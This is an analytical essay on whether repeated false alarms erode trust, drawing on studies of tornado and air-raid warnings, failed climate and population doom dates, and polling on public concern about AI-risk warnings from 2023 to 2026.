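Actual and perceived false alarms are almost separate subjects, because the weather service doesn't announce that a warning was false and people have to judge from what they see and hear. If a tornado touches down ten miles away, the official records may count the warning as correct, while someone who spent half an hour sheltering in a closet may consider it a false alarm. Conversely, a violent storm that produces no tornado can bring down enough trees to convince people that the warning was right.

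The official false alarm ratio is also a crude measure of how many false alarms people have experienced. About 30 percent of the people Lim and colleagues surveyed lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false. A county with no tornadoes has a ratio of 100 percent whether it had two warnings or 30, but any cry-wolf effect would probably be much stronger after 30.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41 percent of respondents described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35 percent described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them thought the forecasters were lying. About 7 percent described a siren test or a malfunction. Respondents' definitions did not predict how they responded to warnings.

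Casualties also differ from intentions, because people who want to take shelter may not be able to. In January 2017, two tornadoes killed 16 people in southern Georgia within about 12 hours. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors, 13 of whom lived in manufactured homes, which give little protection. The survivors had followed the threat closely and tried to respond, even though the local weather office issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day, enough to make complacency possible. Many had nowhere safe to go. Neither of the two manufactured-home parks where most of the victims died had a storm shelter.

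The researchers could only interview survivors, and people who ignored the warnings were less likely to survive. But the interviews show how casualties caused by a lack of shelters could be mistaken for the result of distrust in warnings. If areas with high false alarm ratios also have more people with nowhere to go, Simmons and Sutter's estimates of the effect of false alarms on casualties will be too high.

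The tornado evidence is consistent with either a modest cry-wolf effect, like the one LeClerc and Joslyn found in their road-salting game, or no effect. It is hard to reconcile with the fable, in which everyone stays at home after a few false alarms, because Americans still take shelter from tornadoes even though most of the warnings they hear are false.

### Air raids and warning fatigue

War produces far more alerts than weather does. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian government helped develop a phone app that warned people of air raids. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study how people responded to more than 3,000 of these alerts. In March and April, people moved quickly, and their phones lost altitude, which suggests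 they were going underground. By late summer they moved much less, and the change in altitude had almost disappeared.

If this was the cry-wolf effect, the response should have fallen most where alerts had usually been false. The researchers divided the alerts by how often recent ones in the same area had been followed by an attack, and the response fell by about the same amount in both groups. They then divided the alerts by how much of the previous three weeks the area had spent under alert. This made no difference at the start of the war, but later in the war, people who had spent longer under alert responded less. Van Dijcke and colleagues concluded that the main cause was fatigue.

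The test may not rule out the cry-wolf effect entirely. False alarms could have been common in both groups, and people who followed the national news might have lost trust in the alerts wherever they lived. But if false alarms were the main cause of the weaker response, people in areas with fewer of them should have responded better.

Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that the alerts still prevented between about 1,270 and 1,620 civilian casualties, equal to 35 to 45 percent of the number recorded. If people had kept responding as they did at first, they could have avoided another 8 to 15 percent of the recorded casualties. The fatigue was not permanent. When the government also issued nationwide warnings around certain public holidays, based on intelligence about Russian plans, people's response to the local alerts was about 50 percent stronger. People seem to have needed a reason to think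 that an alert was different from earlier ones.

Response to repeated alerts can fall for reasons other than fatigue. Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2025), in *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response to SMS evacuation*, studied 580,000 devices during the wildfires of February 2024 in Valparaíso, Chile. The first text alerts set off an immediate evacuation, and phone connectivity dropped by 80 percent within an hour and a half. They found that later messages had less effect, but people who had already left could not evacuate again.

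### When the alarm itself is broken

The clearest real-life case of the cry-wolf effect may be in Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State. It lies downstream of a 200-foot dam whose failure could send a 30-foot wave through the town. One morning in July 2020, a crew working on the warning system accidentally set off the sirens and a loudspeaker announcement that the dam had failed. People fled, and the roads jammed.

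According to Nautilus, this was the first of eight false alarms in about four years. After each one, the mayor drove to the evacuation site on higher ground and waited for others, but people stopped coming. One resident, Collienne Becker, who had expected to die during the first alarm, said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. She knows waiting is probably the wrong decision, but she no longer trusts the siren.

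This is a reporter's account of one town and includes no measurements. But it fits the fable better than the tornado studies do, because Carnation's dam has never failed and every alarm there has been false, while people in tornado country see real tornadoes, at least on the local news.

A single false alarm can do much less harm. In October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system registered a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. It was the system's first public alert, and it came after a year of almost daily missile alerts. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people shortly afterwards, including some who had not received the alert. Most were still willing to follow the system's instructions and tolerated false alarms fairly well.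 The survey measured attitudes, though, and people might behave differently in the next real earthquake.

Mackie, who studied warnings about Australian bushfires, distinguishes between single and repeated false alarms. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for people who issue warnings, she advises them to explain why a warning was false. If people understand what happened, she writes, they will usually respond to the next warning just as well.

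Whether a false alarm makes people less likely to respond to the next warning probably depends on the explanation for it. If a hurricane turned north at the last minute, people have no reason to distrust the forecaster. A worker setting off a siren by accident is just as easy to understand, but after the eighth time people have a good reason to ignore the siren.

### Whether distrust spreads to other warnings

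Premise 4 also holds that one person's false alarms make people ignore warnings from others. The field studies offer less evidence on this, and most of it counts against the claim. South Carolina's residents doubted the governor and turned to the Weather Channel. In Israel, people were still willing to follow earthquake alerts after a year of constant missile alerts. They judged the two kinds of alert by different standards and were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts.

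Distrust can spread more easily if different warnings arrive through the same channel. Jeannette Sutton, a researcher quoted by Nautilus, worries that Americans who get too many phone alerts about missing people may turn off all emergency alerts, and then miss one about a tornado. This could happen even if they trusted the weather service, because they would have turned off its alerts along with the others.

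Warnings about AI may be more like the phone alerts than like the governor and the Weather Channel. Most people get them from the news and social media, credited to "AI experts" in general, and may not remember which expert named which year. Someone tired of the subject can skip all the warnings at once.

### How warnings about AI differ

Officials issue disaster alerts frequently and for local areas. They ask people to protect themselves, and the disaster sometimes follows. Warnings of AI catastrophe differ in all these respects, and most of the differences should strengthen the cry-wolf effect.

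Dated predictions of AI catastrophe, however, produce false alarms less often. Carnation's residents heard eight false alarms in four years, and Ukrainians heard far more alerts. A prediction that names a year can only fail once, and few of the well-known AI dates will fall due in any one year. If Mackie is right that a single, well-explained false alarm does little harm, this low frequency should weaken the cry-wolf effect. It would do less to prevent fatigue, which doesn't depend on a deadline passing.

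A more serious difference is that nobody could see a warning of human extinction come true. That should strengthen the cry-wolf effect considerably, and it makes Carnation a closer comparison than tornado-prone areas. A serious AI accident short of catastrophe could restore some trust, but Dillon's research suggests that people could also take it as proof that society can cope, especially if nobody explained how much worse it could have been.

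The global scale of the threat should also strengthen the cry-wolf effect. When a hurricane misses Myrtle Beach, it may hit somewhere in North Carolina, and people in Myrtle Beach will see the damage on television. If an AI catastrophe predicted for 2027 doesn't happen, there will be no damage anywhere for people to see. The failed prediction will also be unusually visible, because everybody knows when a year has ended. Tornado warnings expire without any announcement, which may be one reason people think so few of them are false.

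Unlike most official alerts, AI warnings are also contested. No industry gains from persuading people that a tornado warning was foolish. When the predicted date of an AI catastrophe passes, critics will have good reason to remind the public of it, so the loss of trust should be greater. People who lose trust in the warner will also find it harder to check the danger for themselves. Residents who doubted South Carolina's governor could look at a map of the storm, but there is nothing comparable for AI risk that both sides accept.

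The last difference is in the action requested, which is evacuation for hurricanes and support for regulation for AI. *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?*, an analysis of answers about a hypothetical storm, found that the strongest predictors of people's intention to leave were the belief that leaving would keep them safe and the feeling that they could get hurt if they stayed. Neither gives people much reason to support AI regulation, because one voter's support for a law makes almost no difference to that voter's own safety. The cry-wolf effect should therefore be stronger for AI warnings, since it takes less distrust to outweigh a weaker motive.

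However, political support also asks little of people. A family that spent two nights in a motel because of a hurricane that never came has lost money and sleep, and may resent whoever sent them there. Someone who told a pollster in 2026 that AI should be regulated loses nothing if no catastrophe happens in 2027, and has little reason to feel foolish. AI companies and the politicians who had restricted them would lose more from a false alarm, and field studies of householders can't show how either would respond to the next warning.

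## Earlier doom dates in the climate and population debates

Warnings about overpopulation and climate change resemble AI warnings more closely than storm alerts do. The danger is global, and the dates are usually years or decades away. The people who name the dates often want governments to do something expensive, so they have opponents who keep track of them. Many of the dates have now passed, and pollsters asked the public about both subjects before and after. The polls can only suggest what difference the dates made, because nobody can observe what the public would have thought without them.

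### Half a century of climate dates

Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed. Predictions made before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, and later ones an average of 21, so the predicted catastrophe has stayed about two decades away for half a century. A single forecaster who assumed a constant hazard rate could honestly keep moving the date back like this, but these predictions came from many people, most of whom never stated a hazard rate that anyone could check.

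In 43 percent of the predictions, the forecaster mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Those predictions also had a larger online presence than the more careful ones. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did, and Rode and Fischbeck suggest that media outlets that seem to prefer non-scientists may be avoiding uncertainty. Fame could also explain the pattern, since celebrities get coverage whatever they say and may be less inclined to hedge. Either way, people looking for climate predictions online will mostly find the confident ones, which supports premise 1, that the public hears warnings as claims about a named year.

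The study did not test for a cry-wolf effect, although it is often the first thing people cite when they say that climate campaigners have cried wolf. Rode and Fischbeck counted failed forecasts and compared their visibility, but did not examine whether people who had seen one fail trusted the next one less. The 48 expired predictions are also not typical of all 79, because predictions with the nearest dates expire first and tend to come from the boldest forecasters.

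### The famines of the 1970s

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors made one of the oldest dated population predictions. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on November 13, 2026. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) explains that they expected people to find enough food but be "squeezed to death." Mathematically, a growing population can reach infinity on a particular day if each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 40 years, the next 20, the next 10 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 80 years. Growth slowed instead, and the population was about 8.3 billion when the day arrived. Since 66 years had passed, the failed prediction probably led few people to lose trust in anyone.

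The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation by dates that his readers would live to see. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", as Smithsonian Magazine recounts. In the 1971 revision, he changed the period to "the 1970s and 1980s", extending it by ten years after only three had passed. He also forecast in the revision that at least ten million people would starve in each year of the 1970s. He gave no probabilities, and he wrote that a substantial rise in the world death rate was now unavoidable.

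Ehrlich's prediction did not come true. According to Deseret News (2026), deaths from large famines fell dramatically between 1970 and 2022, and the undernourished share of the world's population fell from between 30 and 35 percent in 1970 to about 10 percent in the last decade, even though the population more than doubled. Population Connection, a campaign group that Ehrlich led when it was called Zero Population Growth, reports his defense that he meant the warnings to prevent the famines and that nobody could have foreseen how much the Green Revolution would raise crop yields. But a forecaster who cannot foresee advances in farming should not be certain that they won't come. Ehrlich stated his prediction without qualification, so his critics were entitled to judge it as a claim of certainty.

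Critics have cited Paul Ehrlich's failed famine forecast against him for decades. On the fortieth anniversary of *The Population Bomb*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Real Population Bomb* contrasted the forecast with figures showing that food production per person had risen by more than a quarter. When Ehrlich wrote a paper warning that climate change and population growth could cause civilization to collapse, The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, opened its response by quoting the old famine forecast and remarked that "only the dates have changed". Ehrlich died in March 2026, and in November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute to him. Within about two weeks, Bolt (2026) had used the tribute to criticize the journal in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, and Demsas (2026) had complained in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong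 about everything* that the journal put "failed predictions" in quotation marks.

People fear that those who warn about AI will be treated as Ehrlich was. His opponents used his dated predictions against him for the rest of his life, against his warnings on another subject, and finally against an institution that honored him. His case shows that critics will try to use one failed date to spread distrust to other claims and institutions, but polls on population suggest that they mostly didn't persuade the public.

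| Year | Americans worried about population growth |
|---|---|
| 1959 | 21% |
| 1965 | 30% |
| 1992 | 68% |
| 1999 | 48% |

These figures come from Gallup, which asked about the growth that experts were predicting for the coming decades. By 1992 both of Ehrlich's decades had ended without the famines, yet more than twice as many people were worried as in 1965. It does not seem very likely that worry was even higher in the 1970s and already falling by 1992. Gallup did not ask the question in between, but answers to some different questions in 1971, at the height of the book's fame, showed fairly subdued concern. In 1994, 48 percent of voters in a Pew poll still called population growth a "very serious" problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Support Found for U.S. Role in Population Control Efforts*.

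Worry did fall later in the 1990s. *Public Opinion on Population Issues* suggests that some people had learned that population growth was slowing. If so, they were responding to news about the danger itself, not deciding that the people who warned about it were frauds.

In 2026, shortly after Ehrlich's death, YouGov polled 1,106 Americans and found that 80 percent had no opinion of him and only 3 percent had read his book. But 62 percent said that overpopulation was a serious problem for the world, compared with 37 percent who said the same of low birth rates. When YouGov showed people statements from the book without the dates, more agreed than disagreed that current population growth guarantees an environmental crisis, while only 34 percent agreed that there is not enough food today and 51 percent disagreed. People seem to have kept Ehrlich's vaguer claim about the environment and dropped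 the claim about food, which they could check.

This is only partly reassuring for people who warn about AI. Public concern can survive a failed doom date, but it may not track the danger well. The world's population growth rate has fallen by about half since the 1960s, so a well-informed public would presumably worry less about it now.

The worst consequences of Ehrlich's false alarm came from people who believed it. Demsas writes that India sterilized more than eight million people from 1976 to 1977, sometimes requiring the operation for a ration card. Ehrlich had wanted the United States to help with a coercive campaign there. Dorling writes in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* that Ehrlich's work encouraged the Indian program and China's one-child policy, but also helped make contraception more widely available. Governments had their own reasons for these policies, so it is hard to say how much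 Ehrlich influenced them. Still, it would have been better if some governments had responded less to his warnings, whereas the usual worry about crying wolf is that people will stop responding. The cost-loss rule covers this case if the cost of the precaution includes the harm to the people subjected to it.

### How 2030 became a climate deadline

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported that global warming was likely to reach 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels between 2030 and 2052 if warming continued at the current rate. News outlets soon ran headlines saying the world had 12 years to avoid a climate catastrophe. Twelve years was the early end of the range for reaching 1.5°C, and the late end was 34 years. The damage from climate change grows gradually both below and above 1.5°C.

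*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how climate danger came to be expressed as a deadline. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Over the following decades, researchers and officials expressed the danger as a temperature limit. They then converted the limit into a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before crossing it, and finally into the number of years before the budget runs out. If the budget were 400 billion tonnes and the world emitted 40 billion a year, the budget would last ten years. Halving emissions at once would make it last 20. The deadline therefore depends on what people do, but a countdown clock on a website looks much like a prediction of doom.

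Asayama and colleagues accept that a date conveys urgency better than degrees or tonnes do, and they link the 12-year deadline to the school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. They still think the deadline does more harm than good. They argue that if people expect a sudden catastrophe in 2030 and see only gradual change, they may become cynical and doubt climate science as a whole. They also argue that governments facing a tight deadline tend to look for extensions. Governments could let the temperature overshoot for a while, or they could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which would appear to meet the deadline without cutting any emissions. Asayama and colleagues also expect deadlines to appeal mainly to people who are already worried and to alienate everyone else. They wanted the IPCC to reject the 12-year deadline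 publicly.

Their article is a commentary with no measurements of lost trust, and the deadline it discusses can't fail before 2030. Dierickx (2019), in *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, replied that their case rests on fairly conservative ideas about what might be politically dangerous, and that climate negotiations and movements already organize themselves around a temperature target. The reply is reasonable, because anyone who accepts a temperature limit and knows roughly how fast the world is warming can work out a date, even if nobody mentions it. But it does not justify presenting the early end of the range as the whole range.

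An earlier deadline passed in 2020. Seven prominent figures in climate policy had written in *Nature* in 2017 that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) noted that the time was up and asked what should happen next. Someone whose deadline for action is missed can say that it is now too late, which gives supporters a reason to give up, or announce a new deadline, which makes it look as if the old one never mattered. Someone whose prediction of disaster fails at least has the good news that the disaster hasn't happened.

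Some climate scientists have challenged poorly founded dates before they passed. In the 2010s, a few researchers predicted that Arctic sea ice would soon disappear. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, recalls that he and others criticized them at the time for extending a curve with no physical basis. Outsiders who were paying attention could therefore tell those researchers apart from the rest of the field. Schmidt doubts that anyone knows whether bold warnings help by widening the debate or do harm by provoking a backlash, and says there are examples of both.

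### Whether distrust followed the dates or the parties

In the United States, concern about climate change has not declined as more doom dates have passed. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that 44 percent of adults worried "a great deal" in March 2026, close to the record of 46 percent in 2020 and far above the low of 25 percent in 2011. If expired dates had steadily worn down the public's trust, concern should have fallen.

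Gallup also asks whether the news exaggerates the seriousness of global warming, which is closer to the accusation of crying wolf. The share who said yes reached 40 percent in 2009 and, according to Roll Call's *Most Consider Global Warming Accounts are Exaggerated* (2014), stayed at or above that level for the next five years. It fell to about a third by 2016, was back up to 41 percent in 2025, and dropped to 32 percent in 2026. Doom dates only accumulate over time, so they are a poor explanation for a share that both rises and falls.

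Party loyalty explains much more. The table gives the share of each group who told Gallup that human pollution is the main cause of rising temperatures.

| | 2001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 72% | 90% |
| Independents | 59% | 65% |
| Republicans | 52% | 28% |

The same dates passed for all three groups, yet two became more convinced and one much less so. In 2026, 71 percent of Republicans thought the news exaggerated global warming, compared with 3 percent of Democrats. The parties are also far apart on policy. In a Pew poll covered by Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted the government to do more.

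Surveys in other countries also suggest that politics matters more to trust in climate scientists than the record of predictions does. *Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* (Ghasemi, Cologna and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 69,534 people in 68 countries and found moderately high trust in climate scientists, only slightly lower than trust in scientists generally. The difference was larger among people on the right. Columbia Public Health describes a study of 26 countries, in 22 of which people on the right trusted climate scientists less. In China and Indonesia, people on the left trusted them less, and in Egypt and Georgia politics made no difference. Failed predictions reach readers in all these countries, and it's hard to see why they would lower trust on the right in one place and on the left in another.

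The dates may still have done damage. They could partly explain the slightly lower trust in climate scientists, and these surveys were taken at one time, so they can't show whether trust used to be higher. Dates and party loyalty may also work together. Conservative outlets have publicized failed predictions far more than liberal outlets have, so a Republican is more likely to have heard of them, and someone who already dislikes climate policy will find them more persuasive. If so, a failed date mostly gives people a better argument for a view they already hold. That would still matter, because a skeptical minority can be enough to block action, according to *Distrust in climate scientists comes from a minority*, Scimex's summary of a research review.

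Partisan loyalties can form after a warning, as they did over population. Concern about population growth crossed party lines in 1968, but according to The Conversation, the culture wars of the 1970s changed this. Fights over abortion and family planning would probably have divided people over population even if Ehrlich had never predicted disaster in a particular decade.

Deadlines may also do harm by discouraging people who still believe in the danger, and the polls contain one sign of this. In the Pew survey, 62 percent of Americans thought that countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change, up nine points from four years earlier. Among Democrats, the figure had risen 18 points, to 69 percent. Democrats are the people most likely to have believed the deadlines, and if they expect the world to miss them, they may conclude that there is no point in trying. However,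 Pew did not ask about deadlines, and the more obvious explanation for the rise is that the Trump administration had been reversing climate policies.

Concern about nuclear war has lasted even longer without a war to confirm it. Campaigners have warned of one since the 1950s, and few people regard them as discredited. In the 1994 Pew poll, voters rated the spread of nuclear weapons about as serious a problem as population growth, even though the Cold War was over. Most campaigners warned that a war could start at any time and did not name a year, which may have protected their credibility. They also had the advantage that everybody agrees the weapons exist and knows what they did to Hiroshima, so nobody has to take a forecaster's word for how bad a nuclear war would be. People who warn about AI could also avoid naming a year, but they lack the other advantage.

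### Believers after the date

A failed date might also affect the people who believed in it most. The best-known research on this is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said that aliens had told her of a great flood on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue the believers. According to the book, when neither came, the group became more convinced and started looking for converts, which it had previously avoided doing. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people who have given up a great deal for a belief will look for ways to keep it.

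*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) argues from Festinger's newly opened papers that most of this is untrue. Martin's followers had been seeking converts for months, through magazine articles, letters to editors and talks with teenagers who came to the house. After the flood did not come, Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. The researchers had also interfered. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and on the night itself he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Martin wrote the message that the group's goodness had saved the world only after he came back and announced that his doubts were gone. *When Prophecy Fails* presents that message as the believers' own way of coping.

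Kelly adds that later researchers generally did not find the surge in recruitment in similar groups. A Baha'i group shrank and became less enthusiastic after its prediction failed, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after theirs. The Witnesses survived, however, and earlier reviewers concluded that many religious groups survive failed predictions. Kelly replies that groups that fall apart are harder to find and study. Not everyone thinks he has overturned the original research, according to a passage from The Debrief quoted by SocraticGadfly (2025). Decades of other experiments also support cognitive dissonance, so the theory does not depend on Martin's group.

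Kelly's evidence suggests that a warner could lose many of his supporters when a predicted date passes. People who compare AI warners to a doomsday cult often assume the opposite, that the believers will only become more fervent. Losing supporters would hurt a campaign more than losing the general public, most of whom were never going to volunteer or give money.

Ehrlich behaved more like Festinger's believers than Martin did. Fifty years after his book came out, he conceded, according to Reason, that "many details and timings of events" had been wrong, but he maintained that the book was correct overall and called the collapse of civilization a near certainty within decades. Rotter (2026), *Paul Ehrlich, an Unapologetic, Zero Integrity, Anti-Human*, is a hostile article written for a website that disputes mainstream climate science, but it says that Ehrlich could have redeemed himself at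 any time in the past 25 years by saying, "I was wrong. Thank God I was wrong."

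## Whether AI warners have lost trust so far

Critics of AI warnings were talking about crying wolf while the best-known dates were still years away, whereas Ehrlich's critics couldn't call his forecast a failure until the 1970s ended. Some of the people giving the AI warnings had the same worry. If premises 3 and 4 hold for AI, a loss of trust might already show up in opinion polls and in how people received the latest warnings.

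### The fear of a quiet 2028

In the spring of 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development, and politicians began to discuss human extinction. Some AI safety researchers feared this had happened too soon. They imagined a 2028 in which AI had done a lot of good and some everyday harm, but had caused nothing close to a catastrophe. That would embarrass the politicians who had talked about extinction and make the critics who had talked about everyday harms all along look sensible. If the danger became acute only after that, people would no longer want to hear about it.

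Others replied that AI would keep improving, so people in 2028 would think the warnings had been early rather than silly. But someone who uses AI every day without being harmed might decide that it is safe. An early poll suggests that using AI didn't reassure people. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63 percent of Americans who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Adults under 30 were also twice as likely to be concerned as those over 64, and they probably used AI more, so age may explain the difference better than use does.

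Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, raised a similar concern about aggressive timelines in *MIT Technology Review* in December 2025. The magazine was interviewing people who warn about AI, who had just had a bad few months. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* recounts that many people had expected OpenAI's GPT-5 to be a big step toward AGI and were disappointed when it came out that August. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong." Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong."

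None of the well-known recent dates had passed when Sacks and Krishnan said this. Officials will evidently dismiss a forecast before its deadline if a product disappoints them. It isn't clear that the two had lost any trust in the warners, since they may never have had much. Their verdict also looks premature now, because just over a year later METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

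The people interviewed said their case had never depended on AGI being close. According to Obsolete, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that it "isn't about imminence," and Toner said that AGI arriving even within the next 30 years would justify having many people work on safety. This describes the argument fairly, but listeners who remember only the dates may still lose trust in them.

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay from inside the movement, proposed around the time of *AI 2027* that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation "feels basically like it does today". The essay describes this condition as hard to define. By December 2026, AI's abilities had changed enormously since the essay was written, but most people's lives had not. In 2028, warners who looked at abilities would therefore carry on, while critics who looked at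 daily life would say it was time to stop.

### Jacob Coxon's warning and its critics

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted on X that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives." He wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed that the belief was sincere and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. His post got about 37 million views. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

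The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, finds it odd that Coxon, a junior researcher, had such an effect by repeating claims that others had made for years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about the danger in 2014, Stephen Hawking regularly warned about it, and governments have discussed it at summits. Ball suggests that Coxon's warning may have finally prompted people who were already uneasy about AI to react.

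People still listened to Coxon after twelve years of warnings, which is some evidence against the idea that the earlier ones had used up the public's patience. But Coxon was a new voice, and he had given up his job, which made it harder to accuse him of advertising his employer's products. People may have trusted him without trusting those who had warned them before, much as South Carolina's residents turned from the governor to the Weather Channel.

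In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus defends Coxon against false claims about his career and accepts him as a witness to what people at the two companies think. But knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on how a war between humans and machines would go. Marcus says he has never seen anyone in Coxon's camp convincingly explain how a superintelligent AI that wanted to kill people would manage to kill everyone.

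That objection is serious but unrelated to dates. The essay's full title, however, ends with "by 2030." Coxon had said that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the title denies that it *will*. If 2030 ends without a catastrophe, people who remember the title will think Coxon was wrong, even though he gave no probability and was partly describing what his colleagues believed. Hubinger gave a probability of a little over 10 percent, so he should lose hardly any credibility if ten years pass without a catastrophe.

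Hardly any of the predicted disaster dates have passed, and *AI 2027* has done better than most forecasters on AI's abilities. That record is hard to reconcile with the writer Casey Mock's claim, which Marcus quotes in his earlier essay on doomers, that their predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception." Marcus himself wrote in the summer of 2025 that timelines of two to three years failed "the sniff test", partly because AI models could not reliably count letters or follow the rules of chess. Those weaknesses were real, but they were a poor guide to AI's progress over the next year, when it solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

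Marcus also thinks the wrong people believed the warnings, which is almost the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. In his account, investors heard that AI might be powerful enough to end the world and gave the companies billions more, and the US government came to see the technology as vital to the nation. This resembles the harm Ehrlich did through governments that took him seriously. His claim is hard to test, because investors could also see the companies' revenue growing, but warners could lose the public's trust and still help speed up what they fear.

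Jones, who likened the industry to the boy who cried wolf, comes closest to the standard accusation. He lists warnings about mass unemployment, loss of control and other risks, and says that none of these things has happened. But he wrote about a month after Hubinger gave his ten-year estimate, too soon for it to have failed. His argument is better when he turns to the dangers he does believe in, such as rogue AI building bioweapons. He fears that people who keep hearing round numbers with little evidence behind them will no longer be able to tell which warnings are serious.

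Ball objects to the framing of the warnings and doesn't want to argue about numbers. In that framing, a few brilliant men build something beyond everyone else's understanding and so become the only people qualified to judge it. A failed prediction will make little difference to people who distrust the warnings for this reason, because they would have distrusted them anyway.

Together, these complaints amount to an accusation of crying wolf that doesn't depend on a failed prediction. People who seldom say what would change their minds keep telling the public that the next AI system might be the dangerous one. Listeners who can't check the evidence can't tell whether this year's warning is better founded than last year's. This is a real problem, but it is different from having made a wrong prediction.

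### GPT-2 and the search for a failed prediction

Critics often cite GPT-2 as an early false alarm. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but held back the full version because it thought people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. Many people now remember this as a claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and some count it as the first in a series of false alarms about AI destroying the world.

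OpenAI was worried about misuse and wasn't forecasting a catastrophe. People later used AI to write spam and fake articles in bulk, though mostly with better models. The precaution delayed one model by about nine months, so under the cost-loss rule even a small chance of serious misuse could have justified it. Grace describes hurrying to deny that anyone had cried wolf over an early GPT model, which shows how defensive people in the field became about such episodes.

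Defenders say that critics of the warners rarely cite a specific prediction of catastrophe that failed. The 2023 letter asked for a pause without saying when disaster would come, and defenders argue that asking for a precaution is not the same as predicting disaster without it. Hinton said that year that AI smarter than people might arrive within five to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. When one defender asked on Twitter for examples of failed predictions, none of the replies contained a clear one, although fewer than 10,000 people saw the request.

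This mostly holds up for disasters but not for superintelligence, since Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky all named dates that have passed. Critics also have a point about some of the precautions. In 2023 some people proposed strict oversight of models trained with as few as 10²³ arithmetic operations, a level that companies had already passed without disaster. If each model above that line had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 300 of them safely would be only 5 percent. These proposals weren't predictions, but anyone who keeps the same threshold as the number of harmless models above it grows is ignoring evidence.

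The defense is also easier for people who won't name a date. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to name one in recent years, so nobody can accuse him of missing a deadline. But some defenders accept that it will be fair to say they cried wolf if AI capable of overpowering humanity hasn't appeared by the mid-2030s.

### What Americans have told pollsters since 2023

If warners had been losing the public's trust, concern about AI should have fallen. Three pollsters have each repeated a question often enough to check whether it has. YouGov asks how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race." Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than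 good.

| Share of Americans who | 2023 | In between | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| are very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | 36% (late 2024) | 45% |
| are more concerned than excited about AI | 52% | 50% (2025) | 52% |
| think AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% (2025) | 39% |

On all three questions, Americans were about as worried in 2026 as they had been in 2023. The first figure comes from a YouGov survey of 20,810 adults in April 2023, the low point from a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults reported by MarketingProfs, and the latest from a survey of 1,099 adults around the start of April by YouGov (2026). Samples of about 1,100 have a margin of error of around four points, so the fall between 2023 and late 2024 was probably real.

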